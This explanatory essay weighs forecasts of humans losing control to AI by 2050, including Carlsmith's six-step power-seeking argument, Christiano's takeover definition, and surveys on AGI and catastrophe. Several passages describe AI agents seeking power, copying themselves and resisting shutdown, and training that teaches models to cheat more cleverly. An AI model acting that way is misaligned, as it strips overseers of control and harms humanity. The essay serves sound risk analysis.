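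Stuart Russell has raised a more alarming version of the same concern. He told NDTV that people are already handing more and more of civilisation's operations to machines, one office worker, government and university at a time. He expects people's abilities to weaken as they do less mental work, which would make them more dependent on machines and lead them to hand over still more. He called the result the "cognitive enfeeblement of the human race".

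The colonoscopy and programming studies make the first half of this cycle plausible, but they don't show that it leads in only one direction, as Russell claims. Schools still teach arithmetic decades after pocket calculators became cheap, because parents and governments decided children should learn it anyway. The cycle would continue without limit only if people stopped making such decisions, perhaps because they no longer saw what the skill was for.

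#### What experts expected in 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, executives, researchers and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. According to Pew's report, *The Future of Human Agency*, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes. The respondents were not a random sample, so the results can't be reliably generalised to all experts.

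Their reasons are more useful than the percentages. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. Melissa Michelson, a political scientist, expected AI to make recommendations and people to make the final decisions. Both could be right about the loan officer, who can make the final decision but approves whatever the software recommends.

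In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the futurist Jamais Cascio predicted that the most common situation in 2035 would be one where people wrongly believed they were in control. They would choose freely among the options on the screen, but the system would already have left some out, often because they were hard to express in code. He thought this would matter little as long as people could still choose something that was not on the list.

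### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world without becoming independent of it. They expect AI's effects to take decades and control to remain mainly with people and organisations. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

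Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that the delay would occur even if AI kept improving. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage can only happen so fast, and better AI cannot remove all these limits because many lie outside the technology. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, whose owners gained little until they had rebuilt their plants around the new motors.

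This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation. It is weaker against a gradual loss of control by 2050, since "decades" from 2025 means roughly mid-century. An institution that takes thirty years to adopt AI might also need thirty years to give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

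Narayanan and Kapoor's account of work also depends on people being able to supervise AI effectively. They argue that people can control AI without first making its goals match their own, and that this does not seem particularly hard. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment were supervising a system, and most of the least experienced failed to correct it when it was wrong. If supervision becomes the main human job, automation bias will affect the work meant to keep people in control. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that organisations can design better supervision, for instance by having the radiologist record a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion.

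Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view as AI has improved. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan repeated that the changes would take decades and said that people have a lot of collective power to shape them. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, *At a glance*, lists a June 2026 essay arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and will not. The guide also describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's and says of what follows, "We do not know." They accept that their framework may need revising eventually.

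Some critics think the word "normal" hides the main issue. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people turned to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what work will be left when machines replace brain power too. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do much of what people do within a few decades. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they need not stay gradual or resemble those of earlier inventions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says people cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects.

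How people adopt AI today cannot settle the disagreement. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That is evidence against claims of sudden upheaval, but a gradual loss of control would look just as ordinary in its early years, while loan officers still had their jobs and the software gave them good advice. Evidence could distinguish the two views only later, when people tried to change something important against the advice of the systems they used.

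### Would owners and voters resist?

People would probably object as this happened. In the Pew canvass, Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued that companies could not sell systems that failed to improve people's lives, and that people would be able to override most systems. Shareholders can dismiss managers who lose control of a company. People without jobs can still vote, and the treatment of pensioners suggests that this gives them influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies try not to offend them because they vote in large numbers.

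Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing the problem is not enough. A customer may dislike automated lending and still take the cheaper loan. A country that restrains AI may become poorer and weaker than one that does not, so they expect most limits to work only temporarily unless many countries adopt them together. They also cite an argument that people who own capital can still lose power during rapid growth, as the English landed aristocracy lost much of its power to industrial entrepreneurs.

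That example supports only part of the claim. The aristocrats lost power to other people, and today's voters might likewise lose power to the owners of AI companies. This would be a grave loss for most of humanity, but the owners could still change course. Humans would lose control altogether only if the owners became as dependent on AI as everyone else, for instance because any owner who overruled an AI system lost money to rivals who did not.

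The example of pensioners also depends on officials counting votes honestly, and on soldiers and police accepting the result. If AI systems did all this work for a small group of leaders, an election might no longer be able to remove those leaders. Democracies could guard against this by keeping people in those jobs, even where AI would be cheaper. This would cost much less than keeping people in every job, which makes it one of the easier forms of resistance to sustain.

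Some people already openly oppose handing society over to AI. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post that people could lose control to self-improving AI. Common Dreams quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted everyone to have more power to act, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". In September, two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

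Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's post but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down, call for governments to intervene, or describe the alternative path. Fithian proposed that companies stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an agreement with China.

Like Amodei, Wang may sincerely oppose an outcome that his company keeps contributing to. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this of someone under competitive pressure. The loan officer's managers are in the same position on a smaller scale. A rule that applied to every company would ease that pressure, but a bill aimed at superintelligence would not cover the bank's software, which is far from superintelligent.

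## How likely do forecasters think it is by 2050?

No large survey or forecasting panel has included a question on how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2050. Their questions cover related events, such as the arrival of AGI or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and use different deadlines. A few individuals have estimated the chance of losing control, but by 2070 or within the next three years. Published estimates range from well under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

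### Who made the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to forecast better, ran a tournament in the summer of 2022 on the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war and other causes. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on one of the risks. They answered alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead author explains that the researchers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of all people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The test for AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* cautions that nobody had yet checked superforecasters'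 accuracy over such long periods.

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about one. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they looked for the causes of their disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a 2026 question on AGI, which counts as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees it exists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers disasters, with answers from May and June 2026. For some questions, the panel considered two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches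 or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences and journals. It invited 19,874 of them to its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a tenth replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

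The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems as forecasters. The economist Tim Harford described it in a *Financial Times* column in September 2026. Its questions range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide some evidence about the larger ones.

The table also includes three estimates from individuals or small groups. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote his in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave his figures in September 2026. Infobae reported them in *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un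 riesgo alto* (2026). Group figures are medians unless the table gives a mean.

| Who answered, and when | Event | By | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2050 | None | 20.5% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | More than half of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 | 50% |
| Machine-learning researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science | 50% |
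| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | End of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | Slow progress to 2030 | 1% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | The same | 2050 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 5% |
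| AI forecasters, Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | AI kills about 10% of people | 2050 | None stated | Under 5% |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | Superforecasters 2.1%, AI experts 12% |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Study of disagreement, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | Sceptics 0.12%, worried group 20% |
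| Machine-learning researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 2070 | None | 5%, raised in 2022 to over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | September 2029 | None stated | 15% |

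### AGI, catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

A forecast of AGI covers only the first part of the claim, that AI surpasses people at most intellectual work. The wording of the question can move even that date by decades. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why they differ so much.

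The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Half of that 80 per cent falls by 2050, so the experts gave AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by then.

Forecasts of AI disasters depend heavily on how much harm an event must do to count. The same panel that gave a 62 per cent chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage gave between 1 and 5 per cent to one that kills a tenth of humanity. For the smaller event, the forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A faulty program that blacked out a region would count if it did that much harm, even if engineers could switch it off the same day.

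*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its experts gave each of 24 risks, including inequality and disinformation, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if people took practical precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the number of experts as 272 and the deadline as 2030. Most of these catastrophes would leave people in charge, though the figures look far more alarming than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

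Forecasts of deaths from AI are a poor substitute for forecasts of loss of control. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people, those deaths would count even though nobody had lost control of the AI. Forecasts of deaths would also leave out a permanent loss of control that killed nobody.

Among the surveys, the AI Impacts question is the closest to this one because it includes permanent disempowerment. In the 2023 round, the median answer was 10 per cent for a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. That version also had no deadline, so a researcher who expected humans to lose control in 2300 could give the same answer as one who expected it in 2030.

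Carlsmith's probability for 2050 cannot be higher than his probability for 2070, so his original estimate for 2070 implies at most 5 per cent by 2050. The journalist Tom Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". If the loss is irreversible, Christiano's 15 per cent chance by 2029 implies at least 15 per cent by 2050. That is at least three times the probability implied by Carlsmith's original estimate, so the two disagree even after allowing for their different dates.

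People who use the phrase "loss of control" may mean different things by it. In November Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In a reply quoted by the blogger Zvi, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction and others use them for something like gradual disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's six steps

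Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the route to a takeover into six statements about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People can affordably build AI agents that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best people at important tasks: 65 per cent.
2. Developers have strong incentives to build and use such agents: 80 per cent.
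3. It is much harder to build agents that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 per cent.
5. Their power grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

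The probability that all six are true is the product:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Leaving out the last step gives a 5.4 per cent probability of permanent disempowerment, which is very close to what "unstoppable" means here.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10 per cent. Small changes to the values can have that effect. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the product 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would make it under 2 per cent.

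Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the method itself produces low estimates. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and illustrated it with a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is evidently stronger than he looked, so his chances at the fourth should be much better than even, but forecasters often forget to raise them. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 97 per cent, and they may leave out routes that skip a step.

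The objection is a good reason to distrust a long chain, but it does not prove that the true figure is higher. Multiplying the estimates is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People who judge a whole story at once tend to err in the other direction, because vivid detail makes a story feel more probable. A chain can also bias the figure upwards. If avoiding a takeover requires four safeguards to work, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, all four will work only 41 per cent of the time, so a takeover looks more likely than not.

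Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI systems would generally resist shutdown, put the probability at 0.00002 per cent, and Soares put it at more than 77 per cent. Breaking the question into steps made it easier to see which steps the reviewers disagreed about, but it did not bring their estimates closer together.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80 per cent range was June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

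One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, which is a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought the gain doubled every five months and that full automation would correspond to a speed of 20 times, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes

$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings}$$

or about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting point. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

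Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group said that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if there was no major deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

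The researchers used several methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the August model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate. This method deserves the least trust because the model had given the present situation a low probability, and the researchers have not settled why it was wrong. Its predictions also moved later when they required the simulated futures to match an estimate for May as well.

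All of these forecasts depend on METR's figure, for which METR itself gives a wide range. They also assume that nobody slows down, although OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Zvi accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that people will pass the point of no return that year.

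*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures that Christiano gave in Toronto in November. He opened with the point he considered most important, that he sees a "high risk" of AI taking over by late 2029. He defines a takeover as AI systems with their own goals deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This is the sudden kind of unstoppable AI, and gradual delegation would count only if the systems were pursuing their own goals.

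Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He does not expect them to, so he hopes the actual chance is much lower, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action. He gave no date for the even-odds estimate. He said he had no quantitative model and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

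His reasons are mostly about speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI did more for mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning research might speed up similarly, though he concedes that it is messier and needs more computing power. According to Infobae, he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, with low confidence, up from about 50 per cent two months earlier. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), the interviewer summarises him as giving a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is a forecast of what AI could do, so it can consistently be higher than his estimate of an actual takeover.

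### Risk per year

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk is the same every year and adds up to a probability $p$ over $n$ years, the yearly risk is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

A 5 per cent chance over the 24 years to 2050 is about 0.2 per cent a year. A 50 per cent chance over four years is about 16 per cent a year, some 75 times as much. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is at least 1 per cent a year, which falls between the other two estimates.

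A constant risk of 16 per cent a year would reach 98 per cent by 2050. Hardly anyone who fears the next four years believes that. They expect the risk to peak and then fall to a much lower level, so it would be coherent to give a takeover a 50 per cent chance by 2030 and only 55 per cent by 2050. Christiano's September figures cover too short a period to show such a peak. He gave 4 per cent for the first year and 15 per cent for the first three, which implies about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years.

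Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. That implies a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. The yearly risk has no peak, even around 2030, by which time AI matches or surpasses the best people in this scenario. The experts may expect people to adapt as fast as the danger grows. They may also have picked round numbers, and medians for different dates need not describe any one person's view.

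### What divides the camps

Forecasters disagree partly because they start from different comparisons. A sceptic may start with past disasters. No technology has wiped out humanity, and even the Black Death left most people alive, so the sceptic's initial estimate is tiny and only very strong evidence should raise it much. A worried forecaster may start with what happened to other species once a more intelligent one arrived, such as gorillas, which now depend on human goodwill through no choice of their own.

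The 2023 study shows how hard these starting points are to shift. In odds, the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 1 to 830, and the worried group's 20 per cent is 1 to 4. To move a sceptic to the worried group's position, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If both groups accepted evidence that was 10 times as likely, the sceptics would rise to 1.2 per cent and the worried group to 71 per cent. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they agreed about the evidence.

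The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might resolve their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between their forecasts by only about 1 point. Neither group changed its forecast much during the study.

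Forecasters also differ in how far they trust trend lines. Christiano told his audience that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years, according to BetaKit, and he thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely. But a trend in test scores bears mainly on the first two of Carlsmith's steps. If both of those were certain, his total would rise only from 5 to about 10 per cent. To reach an estimate near 50 per cent, a person must also expect training to go wrong and people to fail to correct it. Christiano expects this because he thinks current training teaches models to pursue high scores and sometimes to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. Someone can accept the trend lines and still reject that argument.

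According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists on the expert panel thought that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. The experts disagreed about how people would react, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

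Other sceptics reject the numbers altogether. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reposted in 2026, argues that a forecaster needs either a record of similar cases or a tested theory. Car insurers have such a record, and astronomers who estimate the risk of an asteroid impact have some of both. Narayanan and Kapoor see neither for extinction through AI, so they think governments should not base costly policies on such estimates. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Christiano agrees that there are no similar cases to count, but he wants governments and companies to act at once.

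Using AI systems as forecasters does not solve this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Most of the interesting questions about AI risk are conditional. Nobody will be able to check the Automatic AI Risks Outlook's 2050 forecast for 24 years, either.

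Much of the disagreement may be about timing. When forecasters in the 2023 study estimated the risk over the next thousand years of a wider set of harms, including steep falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. The worried group's median was therefore a third higher than the sceptics', compared with more than a hundred times higher on the narrower, shorter-term question. The sceptics also saw risks in AI, but they thought serious harm would probably take much longer than a century, which would give people time to notice and correct problems.

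## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Many predictions made about AI since 1950 gave dates that have now passed, so they can be checked, unlike forecasts for 2050. The best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. In the past few years, most forecasters have instead expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Early overestimates

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, hoped for a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 the most successful commercial systems still followed hand-written rules for narrow jobs, such as checking orders for computer parts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*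 (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the Dartmouth forecast alongside criticism by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was already attacking such optimism in the 1960s.

Famous quotations are a poor sample of what experts believed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 failures, one per person, and leaves out every prediction that came true, so it cannot show how often predictions fail. It also notes that Turing made his forecast conditional on computers having enough memory, and that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, disputed a magazine's quotation of him. In the 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of his respondents were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014, but hardly anyone quotes them.

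### Armstrong and Sotala's study

A more systematic study began when MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint if a person gave a range, or the named year if a person gave it a 50 per cent chance. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

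Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The first was that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. They found some support for the second theory, that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

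They had expected poor results, because experts become good at prediction mainly when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets almost no feedback. They also distinguished steady work, which project managers can schedule reasonably well, from new insights, which nobody can schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it. If the proof holds up, a solution was closer than they thought likely, which supports their point that insights are hard to date.

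#### The spreadsheet error

The conclusion about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for how each person reached a prediction. As a result, they could count an expert who gave reasons as a non-expert and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Five people appeared in both groups, including Good, who first described the intelligence explosion. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

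Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AGI researchers put 54 per cent of theirs 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups differed, although the numbers in each were small. People may choose to work on AGI because they expect it soon, so their optimism need not mean they are better informed.

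AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further clean-up that removed duplicates, survey results and other entries, leaving 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 were all more optimistic than the median, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. Forecasters looked a similar number of years ahead before and after 2000. People surveyed gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements, perhaps because those with startling views are more likely to publish them.

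The tendency to say "about twenty years" therefore survives in a weaker form, but it is little evidence about accuracy. In the cleaned data, half the predictions of the year by which AI would probably exist were for 2037 or later, so nobody can grade them yet. Someone who predicts every year that AI is twenty years away will be wrong for a long time, but will eventually be right if AI arrives. Simon's failure is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not show that the same forecast made today is wrong.

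### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, described in the previous section, is a better test because participants gave probabilities for events with clear outcomes. They finished forecasting shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025.

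Four of them asked how well AI would do on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

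| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results in the table were not independent, because better language models raised scores on every test at once, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 0.2 per cent on the experts' figures and 0.003 per cent on the superforecasters'. The results surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more than the experts.

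Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

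The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but this does not make their higher estimates of extinction risk more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about risks to humanity by 2100.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Forecasters underestimated AI progress again after ChatGPT, when they had much more evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took between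 six and 18 months.

Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53 per cent a year early. Three of his five formal forecasts still look likely to fall within his stated ranges, and the other two underestimated how fast AI would improve.

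AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize until about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. If OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is correct, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

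Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points in each period, rather than to keep doubling. If a score has risen from 2 to 4 per cent in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 8 per cent after another year, while doubling gives 16 per cent. Doubling was the better guide at low scores, though it cannot continue near 100 per cent.

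The first reason also applies to most of the other forecasts Todd examined. The same faster trend raised scores in mathematics and programming and made AI easier to sell, so a forecaster who misjudged the trend would be wrong on nearly every question. Eighteen months of underestimates may therefore reflect one mistake that many forecasters shared. If they learned to trust the faster trend and it then slowed, their next forecasts would overestimate progress.

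### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is an impressive record, but people noticed the 2021 scenario partly because of how it turned out, which is also why they remember Simon's failed forecast.

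In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast events were moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this figure to about 75 per cent in July, when they had more data, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

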